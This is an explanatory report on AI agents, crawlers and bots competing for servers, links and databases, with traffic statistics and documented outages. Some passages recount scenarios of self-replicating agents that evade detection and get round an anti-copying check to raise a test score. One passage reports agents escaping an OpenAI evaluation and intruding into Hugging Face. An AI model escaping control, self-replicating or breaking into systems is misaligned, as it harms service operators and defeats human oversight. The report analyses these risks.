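# Competition for shared resources among large numbers of AI agents, and its effect on internet traffic and availability

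## What AI agents share on the internet, and what can run out

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as loading web pages or running code, to reach a goal. To do this, it needs machines that belong to other people, and it shares them with other users. Agents read pages from web servers, call online services, rent computing power and spend money. If enough agents need the same resource at once, some will have to wait or go without, and so may the people using it. Some writers have even imagined that this competition could cripple the ordinary internet.

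### From one instruction to many requests

An AI agent is usually built on a large language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot load a web page on its own. Developers give the model tools, such as memory or a web browser, and write code that connects it to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and code together "scaffolding". The agent runs in a loop. The software sends the model a prompt with the task, the results so far and a list of tools. The model outputs the name of the tool to use next and the details that tool needs, such as a web address. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and repeats the process. An agent may also pass part of the work to other agents, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this ability in its definition of an agent.

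A model is a large file of numbers. A computer that has loaded the file can run the loop for many tasks at once, and an operator can load the same file on more machines to run more. Each running instance is a copy of the agent. Training a model is slow and expensive, but starting another copy takes only spare hardware and the money to pay for it.

Each copy sends requests, which are messages asking a server for something, and a single instruction from a person can produce one request or thousands. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured the low end of this range. They asked commercial AI search services questions about pages on two of their own websites and logged every request that arrived. The services of OpenAI and Anthropic sent a median of one request per question, and xAI's sent six in parallel. When the site returned a server error, OpenAI's software sent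 three to eight requests, while Anthropic's stopped after one. When an address kept redirecting the visitor to another address without end, xAI's software sent 57 to 77 requests. The number of requests a website receives per question therefore depends heavily on how the vendor wrote its fetching software.

An agent can make fewer requests per page than a person's browser does. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) explains that a browser requests a page and then its scripts, images and data. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that get all the content of a documentation page in one or two requests. Agents multiply traffic by visiting more pages. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, said in remarks quoted by The Key Executives that a person doing a task might visit five websites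 and an agent will often visit 1,000 times as many, which would be 5,000. Prince offered this as an illustration, and Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so the figure is better read as a guess about heavy users than as an average.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a washing machine under a certain price, and the agent decides to open a shop's website. Before it can send the shop a request, its model has to run on specialised chips in a data centre, and each turn of the agent's loop occupies some of those chips for a while. Each chip can serve only a limited number of copies of the model at once, and chips are expensive, so this first shared resource is scarce.

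The request then crosses an access link, the connection between a computer and the internet. For an agent on a laptop, this is the home or office line, which a family or a few colleagues share. Many agents run elsewhere. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs in a cloud virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. The bot-detection company DataDome sampled its traffic and found that 99.3% of the requests came from cloud and delivery-network infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). Such requests use the data centre's access link, which has far more capacity than a household's. But Chen and colleagues traced xAI's requests to more than a thousand networks, and only 38 of the 100 they checked by hand came from hosting providers.

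The agent's computer also has to look up the numerical address for the shop's name, using a name server. The answers are tiny and computers store them for reuse, so most lookups are answered on the same computer or one nearby. Name lookup uses few resources, but nearly everything depends on it. If the shop's name servers stop responding for long enough, customers can't find the shop even though its website is working.

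Long-distance links, the fibre-optic cables between cities and continents, carry the request onward. Their capacity is the most plentiful resource on the route, and web pages are small compared with video. The median homepage that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes, so a three-gigabyte film is as large as about 19,000 such pages.

The request often reaches a delivery network before it reaches the site's own servers. A delivery network is a set of servers around the world that keep copies of a site's pages and answer on its behalf. Sending a stored copy takes very little work. The network passes a request on to the site's own servers only when it has no usable copy, because few people read the page, its content keeps changing, or it belongs to one customer. It therefore protects a site well when many visitors request the same page, but poorly when each requests a different one.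 This makes it less effective against AI crawlers, which are programs that collect pages in bulk. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, reported that crawlers favour rarely read pages, which its regional servers do not store, so the requests go to its main data centres.

Requests that get past it reach the shop's own web server and, behind that, the database with the prices, stock and accounts. Both have limited capacity, and a modest business may run them on one rented computer. A search for machines in stock under a given price takes only a few hundred bytes to send but can make the database look through many records. When two buyers want the last machine, the database has to process one order before the other. Owners can add web servers fairly easily, but spreading a database across several servers is harder when its records keep changing. Agents that act, rather than only read,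 use this part of a site. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests reached login, payment, account, shopping-cart or form pages.

When the page comes back, the chips have to work again so the model can read it. With Anthropic's basic fetching tool, Chen and colleagues found that the amount of text the model took in grew roughly with the size of the page, up to about 760,000 tokens (pieces of text) for a two-megabyte page. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept the pages they fetched and used them to answer other customers, OpenAI for about half an hour and the other two for a day or more in some tests. This reduces the load on websites, because the shop may receive only one request when a thousand people ask about the same page.

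So the route has more capacity in the middle than at its ends, with the chips at one end and the server and database at the other.

### Capacity, overload and availability

A server is like a café with one barista. Each order is a request, and the weight of what crosses the counter corresponds to bytes. Weight is a poor guide to effort, because a heavy sack of coffee beans takes seconds to hand over, while a light but elaborate drink takes minutes to make. Capacity, written C, is the most that the café can handle in a given time, such as 60 orders an hour. Server capacity is usually measured in requests per second, and link capacity in bits per second.

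If 80 customers arrive in an hour, demand exceeds the café's capacity of 60 and the café is in overload. The queue grows by 20 an hour unless people leave. Saturation is sustained work at full capacity, so that any further customer must wait or give up. A café that receives exactly 60 orders an hour is saturated but not in overload, though a coach party would overload it. Availability is the share of orders, or of opening hours, for which customers get what they asked for soon enough to be of use. A coffee served after the customer's train has left therefore counts as a failure. If 20 of the 80 customers walk out, availability for that hour is 60/80, or 75%, even though the barista never stopped working.

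Slow services, failed services and failed networks look alike from the outside. A slow service still gives correct answers, but late. A failed service gives no answers or only error messages, although requests can still reach it. When a network fails, requests can't get through, even though the services at the far end may be idle and working normally. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collected the explanations for an example of each in the United States during one week of November 2026. At the bank JPMorgan Chase, a software bug delayed transactions involving other banks. Microsoft's Outlook left users without email after an old bug coincided with increased traffic and reduced server capacity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide when the telecommunications network that its air traffic controllers rely on became unstable.

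In the aviation case, the FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Many ordinary web servers would handle that rate, 200 to 250 attempts a second, without trouble, but it overwhelmed older equipment and disrupted 17 of the agency's 22 en-route control centres. Investigators suspected a radar site and a radio site, and a contractor had been installing a router at one of them.

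Officials blamed "overloaded" systems for a ground stop (Associated Press, *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop*, 2026), and many people online blamed AI agents for the whole week's problems. The officials' description does not show where the load came from. Walker found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking and no common cause. Some experts thought AI might have contributed through the rush to write and patch software, but that is a different mechanism from agents competing for a server. The month was not unusual for major outages. The outage tracker Downdetector counted three in 30 days, where five is typical, although it also had its highest weekly number of problem reports in a year.

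### Three populations

Arguments about "the agents" often run together three groups that behave differently and that a website owner would have to handle differently.

Agents working for users act on request, so their number follows human activity, as Muse's daily traffic pattern did in DataDome's data. Behind each agent is a customer or a company that a website can in principle charge or refuse. Crawlers are bots (programs that send requests automatically, with or without an AI model) that collect pages in bulk to train models or build a search index. Most crawlers follow links by fixed rules and make no choices, so they are not agents in the sense used here. Agents outside anyone's control would be copies that nobody can stop or bill, including self-replicating agents that could obtain hardware and start more copies without human help.

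OpenAI runs separate bots for separate purposes. In one publisher's logs, Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) counted 790 requests a day from the bot that gathers training data, 4,400 from the one that indexes pages for search and 11,100 from the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users. Published totals rarely separate bots this clearly. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests of "AI agent traffic" in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of them. Agents that drive a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, after a steep rise. Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* (2026) reported that bot traffic passed human traffic on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, by 57.5% to 42.5% of requests, but as *terms.txt* (2026) points out, that figure does not isolate AI agents.

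*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites publish a file with separate rules for personal agents, training crawlers and malicious bots. The scheme depends on visitors identifying themselves. xAI's fetcher already presents itself as an ordinary browser even though its owner is known, and an agent that nobody controls would have even less reason to identify itself.

### Two imagined collapses

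Large numbers of agents, each pursuing its own goal, might use up enough of these shared resources to make ordinary online services unusable. This concern is older than the present generation of agents. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018* included, among ten "future shocks", a one-page scenario about "AI weeds", simple algorithms that multiply and "slowly choke off the internet". It compared the problem to plastic in the ocean, where everyone contributes a little, nobody is responsible, and the damage builds up. In the scenario, governments might wall off parts of the network, and people might in effect be crowded out. The report introduced all ten shocks with the words "These are not predictions".

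Joelle Jenny, a former diplomat who contributed the scenario, described the mechanism at more length in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*. In her account, nobody has to intend harm. Companies first give general-purpose algorithms the freedom to work across many systems, then the ability to hide from antivirus software, copy themselves and rewrite their own code. Copies that vary and reproduce will evolve, and those best at seizing memory and bandwidth will persist. Jenny calls several of these steps inevitable. This is the weak point of her argument, because somebody would have to decide to take each step, and she doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

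von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023), in *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, wrote a more detailed version at a research programme called AI Safety Camp. It begins with helpful agents that work for their owners. Now and then these bid against one another for the same scarce goods, or try to use the same computing resources and block each other's access. In the story this is a nuisance and no more. The collapse comes from a different population. Developers build an agent to raise its own average score on a set of tests, and it finds a way round the routine that was meant to stop it from copying itself. The copies fill their server, spread to others and flood services with requests. Detection programs remove the copies that are easy to recognise, which leaves the elusive ones to multiply, and these fight over what is left until most online services are unreliable or down.

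The story was tagged "Fiction", and its authors called parts of it unsupported speculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, objected at the time that open-source models were not capable enough to start such a process, though he did not think it completely implausible. Better models have since weakened that objection. Neither scenario gives the number of copies or the capacity of the machines they clog, so readers cannot tell whether the copies would overload one server or the whole internet.

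## How much traffic agents generate, and which services it has disrupted

Most measurements of automated traffic come from companies that stand between websites and their visitors and log each request. The best-known is Cloudflare's figure for June 2026, when bots made about 57.5% of requests for web pages on its network. The figure seems sound, but it measures something narrower than the headlines suggested. In a post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, Matthew Prince wrote that agentic traffic was growing so fast that bots had passed people for the first time in the internet's history. Cloudflare's own records contradict the "first time" claim and give little support to the idea that agents were responsible.

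### What the 57.5% counts

Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview*, the company's public statistics page, describes the measure as the share of HTTP requests for HTML pages. HTTP is the set of rules browsers and bots use to request content from web servers, and an HTML file holds a page's text and layout. The measure leaves out the pictures, scripts and data that a browser fetches afterwards.

The 57.5% is a share of requests, so it doesn't measure bytes or attention. Someone who opens a page and streams a two-hour film from it adds one request to the count, as does a bot that only takes the page's text. The figure also omits some of what people do online, including app use, streaming, gaming and email, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*.

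The measured share of bot traffic can nearly double depending on what is counted. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared the June figure with a share of 30% nine months earlier and raised the possibility that 90% would come next. The 30% also came from Cloudflare, as FlowingData's *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic* shows, but it was a share of web traffic in general. Cloudflare's review of the year (2025) warned that its shares for HTML pages would differ from those on Radar, which then counted requests for all types of content. The apparent jump is therefore probably due to a change in what was counted.

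For example, suppose bots request 57 of every 100 pages and people request the other 43. If bots fetch only the page, while each person's browser also fetches two pictures, bots make 57 of the 186 requests. The same traffic is then 57% bots when counted by pages but 31% when counted by requests. Real browsers usually fetch more than two extra files, and some bots fetch pictures too, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

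Cloudflare's 2025 figures for HTML requests are the fairer comparison. People made 43.5% of those requests on average and non-AI bots made 47.9%, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. Google's crawler, which serves both its search engine and its AI training, made 4.5%, and all other AI bots together made 4.2%. Bots therefore already made about 56.5% of page requests in 2025, one percentage point less than in June 2026.

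Non-AI bots alone made half of all page requests in January 2025, seven percentage points more than people, and their lead reached 25 points in early June. People's share then rose, reaching 47% by 2 December. What Prince saw in 2026 looks more like the end of that rise than a historic first, unless Cloudflare changed how it distinguishes people from bots in between.

Other sources give different dates for when bots overtook people. Thales, a French technology group that sells website protection, put bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, based on its own research and security systems, according to Business News This Week's *Are AI Bots Visiting Your Website More Than Humans*. VPNCentral cites 51% for 2024 from the previous edition of Thales's report, published under the name of its security subsidiary, Imperva. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) states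 that ordinary bots such as search crawlers overtook people more than a decade ago, though its headline calls all of today's bots agents. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Fortune that estimates differ because no provider can see the whole web and the industry has no standard way to measure bots (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*).

Regional figures reflect where the machines are located more than local habits. SiliconANGLE reports that bots generate 68.6% of traffic from North America and, at peak hours, 97% of traffic from Gibraltar, a territory of a few square miles. Cloudflare found that 40% of the world's bot traffic in 2025 came from the United States, and that a quarter of the global total came from Amazon and Google data centres.

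Cloudflare has since published little evidence of a further rise. On 30 September, its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) put automated traffic at "more than half" of traffic to its customers' sites, and in November, Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) still cited the June numbers.

### Did agents drive the rise?

Cloudflare counted a more than 1,700% increase in daily requests from AI agents over a year, to about 18 times the earlier number. The News International's *Cloudflare hits 10m developers, up from 7.4m* reports this figure with the caution that it describes one company's network. If agents had started at 0.1% of all requests, this growth would bring them only to about 1.8%, and most of a ten-percentage-point rise in bots' share would still need another explanation.

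HUMAN Security, a firm that protects websites against fraud and unwanted bots, analysed more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025 for *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). It sorted what it calls AI-driven traffic into training crawlers; AI scrapers, which fetch current information for AI products; and agents, which click, fill in forms and make purchases. Agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold, but from what HUMAN calls "a very low base". By December, agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic.

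Its figures also allow an estimate of how much each kind of traffic contributed to the increase. With all AI-driven traffic in January 2025 set at 100, the total for December was 287.

| Kind of traffic | January 2025 | December 2025 | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | about two-thirds |
| AI scrapers | 10 | 69 | just under a third |
| Agents and agentic browsers | close to 0 | 5 | less than 3% |

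Although agent traffic grew eightyfold, it accounted for less than a thirtieth of the growth in AI-driven traffic. AI-driven traffic is itself only part of automated traffic. HUMAN found that automated traffic grew by 23.5% during the year, while human traffic grew by 3.1%.

The share of this traffic that comes from agents depends on how one defines an agent, and HUMAN's category names don't precisely describe what the categories contain. HUMAN attributes 67.5% of the year's AI-driven traffic to training crawlers, but the bots that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic use to gather training data add up to only 44.5% in its list of individual bots. Adding OpenAI's search indexer and two smaller bots from Perplexity and Google brings the total to 67.4%, so HUMAN probably counted search indexing as training. The scraper category, at 31.9%, is almost exactly the size of a single bot, the one that fetches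 a page when a ChatGPT user asks a question (31.8%). Some of those fetches come from agents in the broad sense, because a model decided which pages to open. Counting all of them would raise the agents' share in December from 1.7% to about 26%, but crawlers would still account for most of the traffic.

Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that, by Cloudflare's figures, 52% of crawler requests were for training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that mix training with search and agent use made more than 36% of requests. Pure search indexing and fetching pages at a user's request together made up less than 12%. In 2025, training generated up to 32 times as many requests as user-prompted fetching. User-prompted fetching grew 21-fold between January and early December of that year, though from the smallest base.

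DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from agents that drive a browser in September 2026, or about 22 a second across all the sites it protects. Cloudflare's much larger network handled an average of 81 million requests of all kinds every second in 2025. Browser-driving agents made well under 1% of the requests that DataDome classes as AI agent traffic. Their September total was nearly five times August's, mostly because of growth in products other than Meta's Muse. But traffic from Comet, Perplexity's browser, fell by 65% between July and September, Help Net Security reported.

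The mix of AI traffic can be very different on individual websites. In the server logs that Search Engine Journal published in November 2026, there were 5,100 fetches a day for Claude users and 2,000 by Anthropic's training crawler. User fetches led by an even wider margin for ChatGPT. On sites whose articles answer common questions, people using AI assistants may already generate more AI traffic than training crawlers do. But the fetches for ChatGPT and Claude users totaled only 16,200 a day, or about one every five seconds, which is a negligible load for almost any web server.

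All of these counts could be too low. Bot detection relies on visitors that identify themselves or behave recognisably, and an agent working through an ordinary browser may do neither. Agents also do much of their work without opening web pages. Many services let programs exchange data with them directly through an application programming interface (API), and these exchanges don't count as requests for HTML pages. According to Osmonbekov, the payments company Stripe attributes to agents 70% of the commands used to reach its data through an API. At Alpaca, a brokerage that customers reach through an API, the agents' share of calls rose from single digits to 30% within a quarter. Agents may therefore affect services built for programs well before they affect a newspaper's website. Neither percentage comes with a volume, so the load on these services is unclear.

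Other errors make the AI companies' share look too large. A bot identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that its author can set to anything. HUMAN found that a significant part of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity did not come from those companies' machines. Attackers use these names because many sites let well-known crawlers through. Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years* that the largest apparent AI crawler on his own site was a program searching for passwords and keys under a nonprofit's name.

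Cloudflare and HUMAN both sell bot management, which identifies automated visitors and decides which to admit, and both gain customers when site owners worry about bots. The effect of this incentive is easiest to see in the wording. Weiss and colleagues write that "agent traffic" crossed a historic threshold, but the evidence they give is the share of traffic from all non-human visitors. They then describe the market for content that Cloudflare wants to run. The slogans deserve more distrust than the counts, because the same two companies published the figures that undercut the slogans.

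### How many requests does a task take?

The case for expecting far more traffic is that agents may visit many more websites than people do. Prince's example, in which a person looks at five websites and an agent looks at up to 5,000, has a plausible basis. People stop after a few shops because looking is tedious, but an agent doesn't get bored, and its owner has no reason to stop it if checking one more shop costs almost nothing.

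How much more traffic an agent generates than a person depends on whether one counts pages, requests, bytes or server work. Suppose a person visits five shops' sites and an agent visits 5,000, each viewing one page per site. If a browser makes 50 requests to display a page and an agent makes one to read it, the person's browser makes 250 requests and the agent makes 5,000. The agent has then requested 1,000 times as many HTML pages but made only 20 times as many requests. The difference in bytes might be smaller still, because pictures are usually larger than text. The work for the shops' own servers could grow nearly 1,000-fold if each has to assemble its page from a database, since a delivery network can supply the other 49 files a browser requests from stored copies.

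The AI search services that Chen and colleagues tested typically made between one and six requests per question, far fewer than the 5,000 in Prince's example. The tests covered only two websites, so they would have missed any visits to hundreds of others, but they do suggest that a typical question leads to only a few requests to a site. SiliconANGLE retold Prince's illustration almost as a finding, writing that chatbots "may search up to 5,000 websites" for a pair of shoes.

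Each extra shop an agent checks costs money, because the model has to read the page. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured for Anthropic's basic fetching tool, their median homepage comes to roughly 60,000 tokens, and 5,000 such pages to 300 million. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, the agent would spend $300 on reading to choose a pair of shoes. Software that removes the page's code before the model sees it can cut this drastically. At 2,000 tokens per page, the bill falls to $10, which is still a lot for choosing shoes but cheap for a company comparing suppliers. A multiplier in the thousands is therefore believable for some valuable tasks, but it could be the average across everything people ask only if reading became far cheaper or agents stopped reading most of what they fetch.

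Prince also expects automated traffic across the internet to be "a thousand times human traffic", possibly within five years, according to Observer. In June 2026 the ratio of automated to human page requests was about 1.35 to 1. To reach 1,000 to 1 in five years, it would have to grow about 3.7-fold every year. At HUMAN's growth rates for 2025, 23.5% for automated traffic and 3.1% for human, it would reach only a little over 3 to 1 in that time. For the forecast to come true, automated traffic as a whole would have to grow faster than its AI-driven part did in 2025, when that part nearly tripled. This could happen if agent traffic keeps growing 18-fold each year and comes to dominate the total, but such rapid growth from almost nothing rarely lasts five years.

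AI companies also have reasons to make fewer requests, since an unnecessary fetch wastes their computing time as well as the website's. On Cloudflare's third-quarter earnings call, Prince described telling OpenAI when pages had changed, so that it could keep its search results fresh without recrawling unchanged pages. This works for pages that many users ask about, but it helps less when an agent needs a current price or seat number.

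### Services that bots have overloaded

Traffic at any of these average levels would not take a well-run website offline. The documented disruptions come from concentrated traffic, in which many requests reach one service in a short time or are for the pages that take the most resources to serve.

The longest outage was at The-Numbers.com, which has published box-office figures for films since 1997. Hackaday summarizes film-industry writer Stephen Follows's interview with the site's founder, Bruce Nash. A first wave of scraping bots arrived around 2024 and a larger one around December 2025. Nash's team tried a few countermeasures, including text aimed at language models, but the site's old architecture could not handle the load, and the free site was essentially offline for a few months. The team had to rework the site substantially to restore a semblance of its original features. The company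 survived because it earns its money by licensing data.

By this account, a major source of the traffic was bots connected with prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events. The likely reason is that bets on a film's opening weekend depend on numbers the site publishes, and whoever sees a new number first can trade before the price moves. Each bettor therefore has a reason to check the page as often as possible, and each bot slows the page for the others. This is nearly the form of competition for a shared resource that Jenny and von Wendt imagined, but it doesn't require AI. A ten-line script can reload a page every second, and the account doesn't show whether a model was directing these bots. Hackaday blames language-model crawlers and "agentic AI" in general terms, without figures for either.

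The Decoder, a news site about AI, had a shorter disruption with a clearer technical record. *Sorry for the outages*, published by the site, reports that heavy bot traffic made it hard to reach from 17 May 2026, and that its database connection dropped several times over a weekend. The hosting company blocked one user-agent string, which reduced the unwanted traffic but also locked out some readers, presumably because ordinary browsers send the same string. The editors named Perplexity, the AI search company, as a suspect but offered no proof. Because bots often identify themselves by other names, the traffic can't be attributed to any company.

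Wikimedia, a much larger operator, has faced the same pressure. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025), by Wikimedia Foundation staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, reports that the bandwidth used for downloading images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. The growth came largely from automated programs collecting openly licensed pictures for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that go through to Wikimedia's main data centres.

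The growth had used up some of the spare capacity that the foundation keeps for surges in public interest. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many readers played a long video of one of his debates, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some users. Engineers then rerouted the traffic. People caused the spike, but crawlers had already raised the level of traffic it started from, and nobody could tell from a traffic log that they had contributed to the slowdown in this way.

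Libraries, museums and archives have large digital collections and small technical staffs. The GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with cultural institutions on open access, surveyed 43 of them for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025). Traffic had recently increased at 39, and 27 of these blamed bots gathering AI training data. Some institutions noticed the growth only when it took their collections offline. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members store research papers, also surveyed its members in 2025. More than 90% of those that replied were encountering aggressive bots, usually more than once a week, and the bots often caused slowdowns or outages. Both surveys may have attracted the institutions with the worst problems, but they are fairly strong evidence that repositories were failing under automated traffic. They are weak evidence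 about who sent it, because respondents relied largely on their own judgement when they attributed it to AI companies.

Websites that host program code are vulnerable to crawlers because they let visitors see every past version of every file, and the server has to generate many of these pages afresh from the project's history. Drew DeVault, the founder of a small host called SourceHut, complained in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025) that crawlers were requesting these pages. He reported dozens of brief outages a week and said that countermeasures took up between 20% and 100% of his working time. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, many of them in people's homes, and no address sent more than one, so a rate limit per address would not stop them. Because the requests did not come from AI companies' published addresses, blocking those addresses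 would not help either, and DeVault could not prove which company, if any, was responsible.

GNOME, a project that develops free desktop software, put a filter called Anubis in front of its code host. The filter makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before loading a page. In two and a half hours, about 81,000 requests arrived and only 3% passed, according to Venerandi's *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* (2025). Most of the rest were probably bots, but the filter also blocks people who have disabled scripts, and it doesn't distinguish crawlers from agents.

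In May 2024, a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files from Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, including almost 10 terabytes in one day. Read the Docs found that a fault in the crawler made it download the same files repeatedly. The site stayed up, but the downloads cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. The incident did not involve competition between crawlers.

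Package registries are shared stores of ready-made software components that developers' tools download. Automated use has dominated them for years, because companies' machines rebuild and test programs around the clock and often download every component anew each time. Sonatype, which runs the registry Maven Central, reported in 2024 that 1% of IP addresses were using 83% of its bandwidth. In September 2025 the organisations behind several registries wrote in a joint statement, *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*, that generative and agentic AI was adding to wasteful automated use. They did not say by how much, and the basic problem predates agents. But a coding agent that installs the same components in a fresh virtual machine for every task would add to this waste, so agents are a more plausible cause of excess traffic here than on a museum's website.

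### Who sent the traffic, and who suffered

The evidence points most strongly to crawlers as the cause of these disruptions. It is good for Wikimedia and Read the Docs but mostly circumstantial for the libraries and museums. SourceHut, GNOME and The Decoder could show that they were receiving automated traffic but not who was sending it. Some of the traffic to The-Numbers.com apparently came from gamblers' bots, though it is not known how those bots were built. The evidence does not establish that agents working for users were the main cause in any of these cases.

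In July 2026, hundreds of agents escaped an internal security evaluation at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This clearly harmed the service, but the damage came from the intrusion, not from the number of requests.

These disruptions have not been attributed to agents partly because most of the well-described cases date from 2024 and 2025, when agents accounted for at most one or two percent of AI-driven traffic. Agents are also hard to distinguish from crawlers. If a thousand people send their agents to compare prices at the same shop, its server receives requests from a thousand unfamiliar browsers in data centres, which looks much like one crawler using a thousand addresses. If the site goes down under that load, its operators may never find out which caused it.

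The traffic that caused trouble was often modest in volume. GNOME received 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, which is only nine a second, a rate that a server sending out stored pages could easily handle. The type of page requested mattered more than the number of requests. Bots asked for old versions of files, rarely viewed records and pages that a database has to assemble. Agents may turn out to create more load per request than crawlers do. HUMAN found that 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages, and a shop's search page is among those that take the most computing work to serve.

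Small services suffered much more than large ones. In Wikimedia's worst hour, pages loaded slowly for some readers, and its engineers had spare routes for the traffic. The-Numbers.com lost its free site for months, and The Decoder's editors asked their readers for technical help. Large platforms have to spend more on hardware and staff time to handle the extra traffic, but a small site can reach the limit of its only database before its staff notice that traffic is growing. A burst of agent traffic too small to show up in Cloudflare's totals could still take such a site offline.

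## How many agents it would take to fill the network

The number of agents that would fill a resource is C/d, where C is the resource's capacity and d is the average demand of one agent. This assumes there is no other traffic, so fewer agents would fill a resource that people already use. Most of the uncertainty is in d, because agents do such different things.

If an agent loads one web page every ten seconds, day and night, and each page is 2.5 megabytes (20 megabits) with its pictures and scripts, the agent uses an average of 2 megabits per second (Mbps). The loading rate and page size are assumptions, and both are probably too high for most agents. An agent that fetches only the HTML would use much less, since the median homepage in Chen and colleagues' tests was 158 kilobytes, about a sixteenth of the size.

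### Links

A million of these agents need 2 terabits per second (Tbps, or trillion bits per second), and a billion need 2,000.

The research firm TeleGeography tracks the capacity of the internet links between countries. Brodsky (2026), in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, reports that this capacity grew by 23% in a year to 2,259 Tbps. About 1.1 billion example agents would fill it if every page came from another country. Many pages would not cross a border, because delivery networks keep copies of popular pages close to readers. If one page in five did, which is a guess, it would take 5.6 billion agents to fill the links.

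Large content and cloud companies also run private networks that bypass the public internet. TeleGeography's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025) includes these networks, so its total of 6,400 Tbps is much higher. Content and cloud networks made up almost three-quarters of demand in 2024. Nearly all the AI traffic in DataDome's sample came from cloud and delivery-network infrastructure, so some of it could travel much of the way on private links.

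The agents' traffic can also be compared with the traffic that people already generate. *Internet Traffic Is Surging Worldwide* (Gaudiaut, 2026) cites International Telecommunication Union figures of about 7,300 exabytes on fixed networks and 1,500 on mobile networks in 2025. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, so the total averages about 2,230 Tbps over the year. (This nearly equals the international capacity only by coincidence, as much of the traffic never leaves its own country.) A billion example agents would therefore almost double the world's traffic. Networks coped when traffic more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, but operators had five years to add the capacity.

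Internet exchanges, where networks hand traffic to one another, also have a lot of spare capacity. DE-CIX (2026), which runs more than 60 of them, recorded a peak of 29.5 Tbps across all its sites during a World Cup match on 7 July 2026. Its customers' connections can carry over 240 Tbps, so there was room for another 105 million example agents. In March, NIC.br's *IX.br hits record 50 Tbit/s of aggregated Internet traffic* (2026) reported a peak of 32 Tbps at São Paulo, the busiest exchange in the world. The members' ports there total 167 Tbps, according to the Internet Society's *IX.br (PTT.br) São Paulo*, which leaves room for about 68 million. These totals slightly overstate the spare capacity, because one network's port can fill up while another's is nearly idle.

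The example agent uses about as much bandwidth as a person watching video. DE-CIX compared its record traffic to 16 million TikTok videos streaming at once, which works out to about 1.8 Mbps each. A three-gigabyte film watched over two hours uses 3.3 Mbps. A billion such agents would use about as much bandwidth as 600 million people watching films at once.

The text a model produces adds very little to an agent's traffic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how much text the world's AI chips can produce, assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb, that rate is 0.001 Mbps, or about 1/1,800 of what the agent uses to load pages. Agent software on a laptop may also have to resend the model everything it has read so far at each turn. Sending 128,000 tokens every half minute would add about 0.14 Mbps, which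 is still small compared with the page traffic.

Network operators interviewed by TeleGeography said AI had not yet caused a massive surge in traffic on the public internet, Brodsky writes. He also cites a study by the company AppLogic, which found that AI traffic was negligible compared with video and social media, although it grew by 90% on fixed networks in 2025. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts that demand for international bandwidth will grow by 24% a year until 2035, but says that AI's contribution can't be separated out.

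### Servers

The same agent sends 0.1 page requests per second. If a modest shop's website can build 50 pages per second, 500 such agents would use all of its capacity. The figure of 50 is another assumption, and real sites range from a handful of pages per second to many thousands.

The number of agents the shop can handle depends heavily on how it serves pages and how the agents use it. If a delivery network answers nine in ten requests from stored copies, the shop can handle 5,000 agents. If each agent spends only a hundredth of its time on this shop, the shop can handle 50,000. If all the agents use a search page that the database can produce only five times a second, the shop can handle only 50.

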